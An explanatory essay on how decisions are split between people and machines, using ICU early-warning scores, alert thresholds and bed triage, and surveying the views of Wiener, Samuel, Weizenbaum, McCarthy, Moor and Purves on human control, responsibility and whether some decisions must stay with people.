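# Dividing decisions between humans and machines, and who answers for value choices

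## What is divided between people and machines

Moral philosophy, engineering and law all consider which decisions people should keep, which they can hand to a machine, and who has to answer for the outcome when a decision depends on values. Engineers call the practical side function allocation, which means settling which parts of a job a person does and which parts a machine does. Philosophers more often write about delegation, which means giving a machine the power to settle a question within limits that a person has set. The subject is older than current AI. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) used examples that included a checkers program and MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics.

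Few decisions in an institution are made wholly by a person or wholly by a machine. For example, hospitals now use software to try to identify early which patients on ordinary wards will suddenly and dangerously deteriorate. Kaiser Permanente (2024), a large American health system, uses a system called the Advance Alert Monitor, which estimates each patient's risk of rapid deterioration from the electronic health record. If the risk passes a threshold, the software alerts a team of specially trained nurses at another site. One of them reviews the patient's condition in depth and then contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital, ideally twelve hours before the predicted deterioration. Kaiser Permanente reports 16% lower mortality among patients in the group that had the system. This is encouraging, but Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without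 Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Kaiser did not show a matching improvement in the process of care, so it is unclear what produced the benefit.

Suppose now that the alerts concern two patients at once, and that the hospital has one free bed in intensive care.

### The parts of the decision

Getting from a blood pressure reading to a patient in that bed takes five steps, and a sixth comes later, when the hospital reviews its rules. Engineers have their own four-stage scheme for dividing such work. A part is factual if more evidence would settle it, and value-laden if the right answer also depends on what matters and how much, so that two people with the same evidence could still disagree. Some parts are mixed.

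| Part | What someone or something has to settle | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | What is this patient's condition now? | Mostly factual |
| Estimating risk | How likely is deterioration in the next day? | Mixed |
| Setting the threshold | How high must the risk be before anyone looks? | Value-laden |
| Choosing the patient | Who gets the bed? | Value-laden |
| Carrying out the choice | Who moves the patient, how and when? | Mostly factual |
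| Revising the policy | Are the rules working, and are they the right rules? | Mixed |

A patient's breathing rate is a matter of fact, but somebody has to count it. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a deterioration model that uses 97 variables, including vital signs, blood results and nurses' records. The most important variable was the highest breathing rate in the previous 24 hours, and one of the three health systems in which the model was tested had more gaps in that kind of data. Doctors tend to order blood gas tests only for patients who already look ill, so the record reflects the staff's earlier judgements as well as the patient's physiology. For this reason, the researchers let a blood gas result lapse after 24 hours instead of carrying it forward indefinitely.

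The estimate of risk partly reflects doctors' decisions, because those decisions help determine the outcome the model predicts. For eCARTv5, "deterioration" means that the patient dies on the ward or moves from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours, and a doctor decides whether to make that move. Edelson and colleagues used the same definition for 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the north-eastern United States. They counted 16,693 admissions with a deterioration and 13,179 with a transfer to intensive care, so most of the outcomes the scores had to predict involved a clinician's decision. A model trained on such records partly estimates which patients doctors have tended to send to intensive care. If doctors have sent too few patients of some kind, the estimate may repeat that pattern.

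The role of values is easier to see in the choice of alert threshold. Edelson and colleagues calculated what eCARTv5 would have done at two settings. At a score of 94, it would have flagged 73,761 admissions and caught 13,989 of the deteriorations. At 97, it would have flagged 46,682 and caught 12,711. The higher threshold would have flagged about 27,000 fewer admissions but missed 1,278 more patients who deteriorated. AgileMD, which sells eCART, is among the study's affiliations, but any score would involve this trade-off. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm, and the hospital can't settle that by measuring patients further. False alarms also do harm, since they can draw nurses and beds away from people who need them more.

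*Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* sets no threshold for its models, because choosing one involves clinical, operational and ethical considerations. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme in which developers show the clinical team the number of alerts and the share of cases caught at several thresholds, and the clinicians choose one. *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* reports that the professional society of American critical care doctors prefers admitting some patients who may not need intensive care to turning away some who do. That preference is a defensible judgement about which error is worse, but nobody could have derived it from the data.

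Someone must also decide which of the two patients gets the intensive care bed. One is very likely to die whether or not he gets it. The other is in less immediate danger, but intensive care would probably save her. A risk score would put him first, a rule of greatest benefit would put her first, and a queue would favour whichever of them the ward referred earlier. Joynt and Schwarz (2026), in *Admission to intensive care*, object that a lottery and first come, first served would both fill beds with people who have little chance of benefiting. They favour admitting those most likely to benefit, as recent international guidance does, but concede that not everyone accepts this. They also hold that when beds are short, the strength of a patient's wish for one must not count, because fairness takes priority over autonomy. Official bodies have disagreed on such points. *Systemising triage*, a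 comparison of guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic, found that the British Medical Association and the Spanish health ministry endorsed first come, first served. It adds that a queue works poorly as a lottery, because when people arrive depends on where they live and how easily they can travel.

Carrying out the choice mostly means acting quickly and properly, and machines can do some of this work. Na, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score*, studied a system in which a score summons the emergency team without waiting for someone to telephone. Values can still matter at this stage, since the patient offered the bed may turn it down. Joynt and Schwarz want the conversation about her goals to happen only after the hospital's final triage decision, so that her preferences cannot influence that decision.

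Revising the policy also mixes questions of fact and value. *Improved performance of an intensive care unit* describes a hospital that switched from admitting patients in order of arrival to admitting them by priority. The patients admitted were then sicker, and hospital mortality fell. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it is factual evidence about what a rule does. It is a value question whether lower mortality among admitted patients is the right aim when others were not admitted. According to *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, Dutch physicians' organisations tried to separate the two kinds of question by writing one document of medical criteria and another of non-medical criteria, and they consulted citizen groups only about the second. But the first four steps of the combined procedure rest mainly on the principle of saving the most lives, which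 is a moral principle even though the steps may look medical.

### Power, ability and the place of the human

Being good at one of these parts does not put a machine in charge of it. Moor separates the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which requires being in the right position and having the authority. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power. Moor uses the same example to answer the objection that computers never decide anything because people merely use them to decide. Voters use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. He concludes that delegating the power to decide means delegating control.

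Ability can be tested, and the more elaborate machine does not always do better. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, eCARTv5 did best, but the National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up without a computer, beat the other two AI products. Joynt and Schwarz read the evidence as showing that doctors' own forecasts of who will survive are roughly as good as many of the common scoring systems, and occasionally better.

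Power depends on how the hospital arranges the work, and it can shift without anyone announcing it. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* reports that when Kaiser extended its system from two pilot hospitals to nineteen more, it removed the scores from ward staff's screens and brought in the remote nurses, who gained a say in decisions. The software also has a share of the power, because the nurses look at patients whose scores pass the threshold. If a patient scores just below it, no remote nurse will look unless someone raises the alarm by another route.

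There are three usual descriptions of the human's role. With a person in the loop, nothing happens until that person approves it. The intensive care doctor reads the software's suggestion and decides whether to assign the bed. With a person on the loop, the machine acts unless someone intervenes. The software would assign the bed unless the doctor objected within, for example, ten minutes. In a fully automated arrangement, the software assigns the bed before anyone reviews the decision. The difference between the first two matters more than their similar names suggest. If the doctor is busy elsewhere, the bed stays unassigned when a person is in the loop, but the software assigns it when a person is on the loop.

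These descriptions fit parts of a decision better than they fit whole systems. At Kaiser, the risk scores are fully automated because no one approves each one, but a nurse is in the loop before the hospital's response team hears about a patient. A hospital can truthfully say it keeps a human in the loop without saying which part of the decision it means. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026) expect humans to be less directly involved as software takes on a wider range of tasks. The narrow tools now on the market mostly leave the final decision to clinicians. In their view, a system that coordinated a whole unit, calling teams and ordering scans, would need more autonomy to be useful, and people would step in for highly critical decisions. Regulators had not approved any such system when the paper was written.

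### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* begins with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished between causing an outcome, being liable for it, having the duties of a role, and having the capacity to understand and control one's conduct. Among later writers on computing, Nissenbaum urged people to distinguish accountability from liability to pay compensation, and Kuflik added a responsibility for oversight.

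A hypothetical death on the ward shows how far apart these can be. The manufacturer sends out a faulty update, which gives a patient a score of 95 instead of 98. The hospital's medical committee has set the alert threshold at 97, so no alert goes out, and the patient dies before morning.

Causal responsibility means having helped cause the death. The software is causally responsible, since a correct score would have raised the alarm. According to Moor, this is the only kind of responsibility a computer can have. It can cause harm, but nobody can sue it, and it is not morally responsible for what it does.

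A person or group is answerable for a decision if others can properly ask them for reasons and blame them if the reasons are bad. The committee chose 97 over 94, so it should be able to explain why a patient at 95 gets no second look. Someone can be answerable without having done anything wrong, and the committee may have an excellent explanation.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear punishment. Here it may well fall on the manufacturer under defective-product law, even if no individual there deserves much blame. Freyer and colleagues contrast this with fault-based liability, which can apply to a careless clinician, hospital or manufacturer. But under European rules, a hospital that substantially modifies the software outside the original manufacturer's control can itself count as the manufacturer.

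The duty to oversee means watching how the system performs and stepping in when necessary. Freyer and colleagues assign it to the hospital, which configures the software and must monitor its use. A hospital that never checked its scores after the update has failed in this duty, even if every patient lived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuflik distinguishes overruling a computer case by case from reviewing it periodically. The night doctor might catch one odd score, but only a periodic review is likely to show that scores across the hospital have slipped by three points.

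In this example, the software caused the death, the committee must explain the threshold, the manufacturer may have to pay, and the hospital should have been watching. In other versions, one doctor would have several of these roles, or it would seem unfair to blame any person for the harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

This leaves open who should choose between the two patients. If more people left the hospital alive when software chose than when any doctor did, someone who cares only about results would have a strong reason to let it choose. Someone else might accept the figures and still think that a human being should make such a choice about another human being. A third person might be thinking of the family of the patient who did not get the bed. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* discusses a worry close to theirs,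 that a computer may decide no worse than a person, but accusing it of wronging someone makes hardly more sense than accusing a heart attack. The case for keeping the decision with a person could therefore rest on better results, the worth of a human deciding, or the need for someone to answer for it.

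## Wiener's view that people must set the purpose and stay able to correct it

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. During the Second World War he worked on a theory of prediction meant to improve anti-aircraft fire, and in 1948 he gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From then until his death in 1964 he wrote about what can happen after people give a machine a goal and start it. He thought that people have to choose the goal and stay able to notice if it was wrong and change it.

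### The governing machine

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, discussed the political implications of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in one of the book's first reviews, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Hardly any computers existed then, as Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner*. Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect data on matters such as production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and work out the best decision for the state. He relied on game theory, the mathematics of players whose best moves depend on what the others do. With this machine, the state would be the best-informed player in every contest and could, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

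Dubarle was not recommending this. He doubted that anyone could predict human affairs reliably, because the rules of human "games" are incomplete and change as people react to them. His example was the Gallup poll's performance in the 1948 American election. He thought the predictions could be stable only if most people were either ignorant, so that a skilled player could exploit them, or willing to leave their decisions to a few privileged players. He feared a world state "worse than hell for every clear mind". According to Triclot, Dubarle had become calmer by 1950, when he wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist.

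Wiener answered him in the 1954 revision of his own book for general readers, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought the machine was far too crude to seize power by itself, but he feared that one group of people would use it to control the rest, or that leaders would adopt political techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had designed them. He thought something like this was already happening in Washington and Moscow, where planners were treating the Cold War as a game to be won. He extended the warning to government bureaus, armies and corporations, which can also pursue a badly chosen goal very efficiently.

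Dubarle's example also shows a difficulty in Wiener's position. The rulers of that state would have set the machine's purpose and could correct it whenever they liked, but no one else could. Human control of a machine is therefore not enough, because a good deal depends on which humans have it. Wiener saw the danger, but when he wrote about the purposes "we" really want, he said little about how people who want different things should decide on them.

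Wiener said that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but too little "know-what", his word for the ability to decide what one's purposes should be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but cared about the mechanism and hardly at all about the music.

Wiener then considered what happens when such people let machines decide for them. A machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, so people should examine the principles it works on before they let it decide their conduct. A machine that can learn need not decide as they would have, or in a way they would accept. In both cases, he wrote, a man who throws his responsibility onto the machine will "find it coming back seated on the whirlwind". A hospital committee that let software assign the last intensive care bed would still have chosen to use the software, and would have to live with the results.

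### Machines that outrun their makers

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore intervene at any time. He conceded that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task before they do, and their criticism would then come too late to be of use. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before the driver can react.

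His main evidence was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. A simple checkers program scores each legal move on a few factors, such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board. It multiplies each score by a weight and plays the move with the highest total. A program that learns also reviews finished games and changes the weights to favour the kinds of position that mostly led to wins. The programmer chooses the factors and the method of adjustment, but the games determine the weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them. He concluded that the designer of such a program has no effective understanding of many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.

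This is why Wiener thought an off switch was not enough. He compared its owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. Someone may be able to stop a machine but lack the information they need to know that they should.

Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells them all, until a large customer switches to cans and sales fall to 60,000. The stock then grows by 40,000 a day, and after 180 days the owner has 7.2 million bottles that nobody wants. The program has run without a fault and done exactly what he told it to do.

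The owner could have set a better goal, such as making only as many bottles as customers order. That would have prevented this surplus, but he would have needed another condition for a flaw in the glass, and another for a new law against that type of bottle. Or he could have visited the warehouse every week. He would have found a surplus of 280,000 bottles after the first week and could have stopped production, whatever the cause. But weekly visits work only because the factory is slow. If it could produce six months' surplus in an hour, he would have to get the goal right beforehand.

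Nuclear war worried Wiener most, because it leaves no time to notice a machine's mistake and correct it. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to use a war game instead. If the game's definition of victory left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes how the time to reconsider an attack was shrinking. A president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return, but he had to decide on missiles within minutes and could not recall them. Wiener had no proof that either side meant to let a learning machine choose when to attack, and later wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the idea.

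Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that they can't effectively interfere with once it has started, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People who can still correct the purpose after the machine has started can probably manage with one that is only roughly right.

Wiener also argued that the wish for a perfect mechanical servant is self-contradictory. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were intelligent enough to help them and completely obedient, but he thought complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This argument is incomplete when applied to machines, because a machine might be very good at finding means without having ends of its own. A weaker version is more convincing. A servant is most useful on questions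 the master cannot answer, which are also the questions where the master is least able to judge the servant's answer.

### Feedback that passes through people

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200. A man from their son's factory then arrives to tell them that their son has died in an accident there, and offers them £200 in consolation. The talisman grants their wish literally, but not in the way they meant. Wiener expected automation to be just as literal, especially with machines that learn. A machine set to win a game will act only to win according to the rules.

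Ordinary wishes are just as incomplete, but people seldom get them all at once. They take a step, compare the result with what they expected, and change course if they don't like where they are going. This is feedback, which means using the results so far to adjust what comes next, and here a person makes the adjustment. A machine can also use feedback to steer itself towards its goal, but Wiener argued that catastrophe is much more likely if nobody can inspect it until it gets there. He said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

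A machine that corrects itself using only its own feedback can fix errors in how it pursues its goal, but not a mistake in the goal itself. For example, hospital software might adjust its alert threshold every night to catch more of the patients who deteriorate. It could improve by that measure for months while exhausted nurses stopped answering the alerts.

For similar reasons, Wiener thought failsafe devices were useful but insufficient. An engineer who knows that pumps sometimes explode can design one to empty itself instead when it fails, but a failsafe does little against a danger that nobody has recognised.

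Wiener suspected that some people wanted to remove themselves from decisions to avoid responsibility. They could blame a terrible decision on a machine that they didn't fully understand but that seemed objective, much as shipwrecked men draw lots to decide whom to eat first. He admitted that this motive is hard to prove in any particular case.

In the sixth chapter, Wiener asks which functions belong to people and which to machines, using translation as his main example. Each superpower wanted to read the other's documents but had too few translators. A machine can learn only if it has a criterion of success. The rules of checkers supply one, but nobody had written complete rules for a good translation. Wiener suggested a partial test, in which one machine translates a text from English into Danish and an independent machine translates it back. A person who knows English must then judge whether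 the result is equivalent to the original. He said that passing this test would be necessary but might not be sufficient.

Wiener therefore proposed that an expert translator should act as the machine's critic and teach it through exercises, as a teacher does with pupils. He also wanted the translator to step in before the machine had finished. The machine could offer several versions of each sentence for the translator to choose from. He thought this approach applied even more strongly to medicine. A machine could pick out signs for the doctor to use, but it did not need to complete the diagnosis alone, and he predicted that a "closed, permanent policy" in a medical machine would sooner or later cause many deaths. He offered no data for this, and he assumed that the expert would catch the machine's mistakes, which needs to be tested by experiment.

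Wiener thought that a translation machine, after enough instruction, might need its critic only for an occasional refresher course. He was much firmer that people must keep reconsidering the standards they apply, because circumstances change.

Wiener's most striking example came from a dinner where he had heard a group of doctors, one of them a Nobel laureate, discuss whether medicine might one day abolish death from old age. Doctors think of themselves as fighting death, which suited a world in which medicine could do little and many children died. If doctors could prolong any life indefinitely, they would have to make a moral decision about almost every death. Wiener believed that humanity could not survive for long if everyone's life were prolonged indefinitely. If an earlier generation had built a machine to prolong life wherever possible, its purpose would have been right when they chose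 it, and no amount of care at the start would have prevented the later trouble. Wiener therefore wanted people to stay able to correct a machine's purpose as well as choose it carefully. He likewise objected to any attempt to make either Marxism or free enterprise permanent.

Wiener's remedy has a serious gap, which he acknowledged. A human critic has to know what good performance looks like, but he wrote that "there are no experts" in nuclear war, the case that frightened him most. Nobody is therefore qualified to be the critic in that case.

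### Which claims depend on weak machines

Some of Wiener's case rested on what computers of his time could not do. In 1964 he thought the brain's chief advantage was its ability to handle vague ideas, and he said that computers would have to reject the material of poems and novels as formless. He wisely limited this claim to computers "of the present day". Language models now write verse from a vague request, and they translate well even though no one has written the complete set of translation rules that he thought impractical.

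In a letter and draft comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) recalled that Wiener had denied that machines were about to turn speech into writing or translate languages without human help. Samuel thought information handling had since gone far beyond Wiener's expectations, while the automatic factory had arrived more slowly than Wiener predicted.

The argument for a human critic of translations weakens as machines improve, and by his own reasoning Wiener should accept that. His warnings about incomplete goals, speed and changing circumstances don't weaken in the same way, because a more capable bottle factory would ruin its owner sooner. In 1954 he described the machine's crudeness as the weakness that had so far kept it from dominating people. Doug Hill's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017) connects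 Wiener's point about speed with the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. Investigators later blamed trading programs. This is only one case, but it is the kind Wiener had in mind, since the damage was done before people understood what was happening.

The reason for people to keep choosing the purposes is less clear if machines become better judges of everything else. Wiener mostly treated the answer as obvious, saying that any sensible man would put human purposes first. Moor also reserves basic goals for people, though he otherwise gives great weight to competence. Wiener's account of learning comes closer to an argument. A machine learns by getting better according to a criterion, so before it can learn which purposes are good, someone must supply a criterion of good purposes, and that person has then already made much of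 the choice. The machine might instead learn from examples of human judgement, but someone would still have to choose whose judgements to use and decide what to do when they conflicted.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it and replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the passages reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, has no will and does not work by magic. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argues, nothing comes out that people have not put in. Any intentions the machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. It can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. He says anyone who denies this must believe either that magic exists or that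 the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

This argument is stronger than it may look because it allows for learning. When the checkers program gave mobility more weight, it was following Samuel's rule for adjusting weights, which served his aim of winning. And if every purpose in the machine comes from a person, people can't excuse themselves by blaming the machine for a bad one. More than twenty years later, Samuel still held that Wiener's fears were largely unjustified and that people who shared them were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

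On this last point, Wiener and Samuel agreed more than Samuel's tone suggests. Wiener had also said that the danger came from what people do with machines, and neither the bottle factory example nor the war game example requires a machine with a will. They disagreed about whether a machine that only carries out its makers' intentions will do what its makers expect.

The checkers program is a fair test because Samuel built it himself. Wiener granted that its skill was in one sense built in, but replied that Samuel could not have foreseen all its habits, or he would have beaten it easily. Instead, it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. The example is limited because Samuel said he was no expert at checkers, and he could beat the program again after some more instruction and practice. But it does show that a person can write every rule a program follows and still be surprised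 by its play.

It also shows that people other than programmers contribute to what goes into a program. The program's weights depended partly on its opponents' moves, and Wiener remarked that badly chosen opponents could ruin a learning chess machine, as bad riders can ruin a horse. He distinguished constraints, which learning cannot change, from preferences, which it can. If a programmer forgot to make the rules of chess a constraint, the machine might change without notice into one that did something other than play chess. Designers can therefore protect an intention if they remember to make it a constraint. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, stated Samuel's claim more carefully, writing that a computer's conclusions follow from its data as well as its program.

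Data can introduce patterns that nobody intended. A deterioration model such as eCARTv5 might repeat doctors' past habits in choosing whom to send to intensive care. Samuel would be right that the software had no will of its own and that people had supplied everything in it. The hospital would still have to discover the pattern by comparing the scores with what happened to the patients, including those who were never transferred.

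## The view that some decisions belong to people however good the machine

Wiener wanted people to choose a machine's purposes and stay able to correct them, largely because machines go wrong in ways their makers don't expect. Some philosophers, lawyers and religious leaders go further and think certain decisions belong to people even if a machine would make them correctly. This view doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, so improving the machines wouldn't refute it. But its defenders have to explain what has gone wrong when a machine reaches the right answer.

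Criminal sentencing is a hard test for this view. Imagine a system that reads the case file and sets the length of a prison sentence more accurately and consistently than judges do. In an interview on the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, the law professor Tim Wu points out that law lacks the fairly objective measures of success that diagnosis and driving have, so accuracy needs a definition here. Suppose that the legislature has already settled what sentences are for, and that a sentence counts as too long if a panel of experienced judges with unlimited time would unanimously shorten it. In this example, whose figures are invented, ordinary judges give too long a sentence to 120 of every 1,000 defendants, and the system does so for 70 of every 1,000.

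### Weizenbaum on judges and psychiatrists

In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. He gave it a script that imitated a psychotherapist by turning much of what the user typed back into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how startled Weizenbaum was when people quickly became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that nobody should give computers the work of a judge or a psychiatrist. He thought it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that people could not tell a computer.

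In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence must always be alien to some human concerns, because it would learn about the world through experience unlike any human being's. He concluded that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision about a defendant or a patient, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024).

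Weizenbaum also thought "judgment" was the wrong word for what a computer does, since it applies logic to its inputs and only one outcome is possible. Readers of the book often describe this as a difference between deciding, which people can program a machine to do, and choosing, which takes judgment. Pope Francis drew a similar line in a 2024 speech to the G7 but reversed the words, saying that machines choose and people decide. The distinction alone can't settle much about which decisions belong to people, because many philosophers believe that human choices are also the only possible outcome of what came before them, and they don't usually conclude that judges should stop deciding cases.

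Bruce Buchanan, one of the developers of the antibiotics program MYCIN, tried to state the whole argument in a few lines. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, gives roughly this version:

1. It is wrong to make anyone undergo treatment as less than a "whole person".
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that language cannot describe.
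3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan doubted the first premise as it stands, because people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous, for example when they vote. This is partly true in court too, where a judge should ignore a defendant's accent and the price of his suit. Weizenbaum gave a reasonable answer when discussing surgeons. He accepted that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the patient while cutting, but thought that somewhere in his inner being he should still see the patient as a whole person. Likewise, a good judge knows which facts about the defendant she is ignoring and why.

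The second premise drew more criticism. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book harshly. In a draft of the review, McCarthy (1976) wrote that taking Weizenbaum literally would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum wanted that. The two then exchanged replies, and in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy offered a counterexample to the claim that different experience prevents understanding. People who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly similar to other people's, despite having had very different experience.

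McCarthy's counterexample of a person who is deaf and blind is weaker than he thought. Such a person still has a human body, gets hungry, depends on a family and expects to die. The example shows that people can understand human life with fewer senses, but not that anything could understand it without living a human life. *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), which a more sympathetic reader at MIT sent to McCarthy, restates the worry as a need for a judge or psychiatrist to share a culture with the person in front of them.

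Moor gave a better reply, which was that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. There may be good reasons to deny an outsider the power to decide, but an informed outsider can still decide well. A visiting doctor may understand a tribe's illnesses better than anyone in the tribe, and a computer that never has an infection may contain a great deal of information about treating one. Language models strengthen this reply because they are trained on an enormous amount of what people have written about their own lives.

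Moor also noticed that "bases" could mean two things. The first is the internal workings that produce the decision. People accept one another as competent while knowing almost nothing about what goes on inside anyone's head, so strange workings alone can't disqualify a machine. The second is the justifications the machine offers. Anyone can examine those, and Moor saw no reason why they must always be bad. A computer might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. He added that justifications matter most for decisions like these, in which people often disagree about which answers are correct, while a record of wins is enough for a bet on a horse.

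Weizenbaum's case against machine psychotherapy holds up better against this than his case against machine judges. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with such therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and he feared that a patient who confided in a machine would come to see himself as a mere object. McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure anyone, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. He wanted machine therapy to pass the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects, and he thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature. Part of the dispute is factual, because researchers could find out whether patients come to see themselves as objects. If they don't, that objection fails. Weizenbaum also feared that machine therapy would damage a whole culture's idea of what a human is, which would be much harder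 to test.

The passage that Berry quotes also contains two different positions. Weizenbaum first writes that the bases on which a computer decides are "always and necessarily" unacceptable. He then writes that people ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. That is a sensible rule, but it would lapse if somebody learned how to make them wise. McCarthy complained that Weizenbaum tended to follow an assertion with its opposite, and on this point the complaint is fair. Weizenbaum mostly argued for the temporary prohibition, and the permanent one needs a further argument.

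McCarthy went further in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), writing that a program might one day know more about humans than humans do, just as humans know more about dogs and apes than those animals know about themselves. This answers the worry about ignorance, but the comparison is unfortunate. Most people would not want a court to decide for them as a vet decides for a dog, even if it knew exactly what was good for them.

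### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) develops two objections to weapons that would choose their own targets, and both also apply to judges.

Their first objection is that machines work by following rules and nobody can codify moral judgement, so machines cannot reproduce it. Codifying it would mean writing a list of rules that gives the right answer in every case. Many philosophers who agree on little else accept that this cannot be done. John Stuart Mill, the utilitarian, accepted that human affairs are so complex that every rule of conduct has exceptions. Even philosophers who believe in moral rules usually think that applying them takes imagination and sensitivity.

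The problem lies in extending this argument to machines, because nobody writes a list of moral rules for a system that learns from examples. Samuel did not write down the weights that made his checkers program play well, and a sentencing system could likewise learn from thousands of past cases which details experienced judges treat as important. It would still follow a procedure, but the procedure might consist of billions of numbers that no person could state as principles. The exceptions Mill had in mind show that short, usable rules fail, but not that every possible computation does. Moor made this point against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1979, writing that what looks capricious at one level may be perfectly lawlike at another.

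A defender of the first objection could reply that the system would only be imitating judgement, and would fail on a case unlike any in its training. This is a serious practical worry, because courts need judgement most in unusual cases. But it is a prediction about performance, which tests could confirm or refute, so the objection gives no reason in principle to rule out systems that learn.

The second objection is that a machine might make the same decisions as a good person, or better ones, but would not be acting for the right reasons, which is part of acting well. To act for a reason, someone must have some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act. On this view, machines have no such attitudes, so even their correct decisions lack something that a good person's decisions have.

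To support this, Purves and colleagues imagine two soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and enlists in order to kill its members, but only ever kills lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules of war and feels nothing about the people he kills. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, and more uneasy about a government that recruited such men as a matter of policy. Since the deaths would be the same if ordinary soldiers fought instead, the unease must be about the men's reasons for killing.

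The premise that machines have no attitudes is open to dispute. Some philosophers think that a belief is a state that plays a certain part in guiding what something does, and a machine could have states like that. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note that ethicists' concerns about such machines often centre on missing capacities such as empathy. Even if the premise is true, whether it matters to the person on trial is a separate question.

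A judge's bad reasons plainly matter to the defendant. If she gives him four years because she despises him, she has wronged him even if four years is the correct sentence. A machine doesn't despise him, so the racist soldier is a poor comparison and the sociopath is a better one. Some of the unease about the sociopath comes from a suspicion that he will behave worse when nobody is watching, which people are supposed to set aside when considering the example but find hard to ignore. The rest comes from the thought that somebody ought to have cared about the reasons. That thought has some force, but it probably matters less than an extra year in prison.

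Purves and colleagues argue that a machine's lack of reasons always counts against letting it make life-or-death decisions, but that other considerations can outweigh this. Weapons that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, for example, might be justified. They also accept the awkward result that their objection applies to an intelligent landmine, because it chooses whom to kill, but not to an ordinary one, which kills whoever steps on it. The intelligent one might spare civilians, which they agree would be a moral improvement.

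The argument may also require more than having a person sign the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits. It would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the draft and sign it if they agreed. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. To act for the right reasons, the referee would have to weigh the evidence and reach the same conclusion, but five minutes leaves little time to do more than sign a draft because it looks competent.

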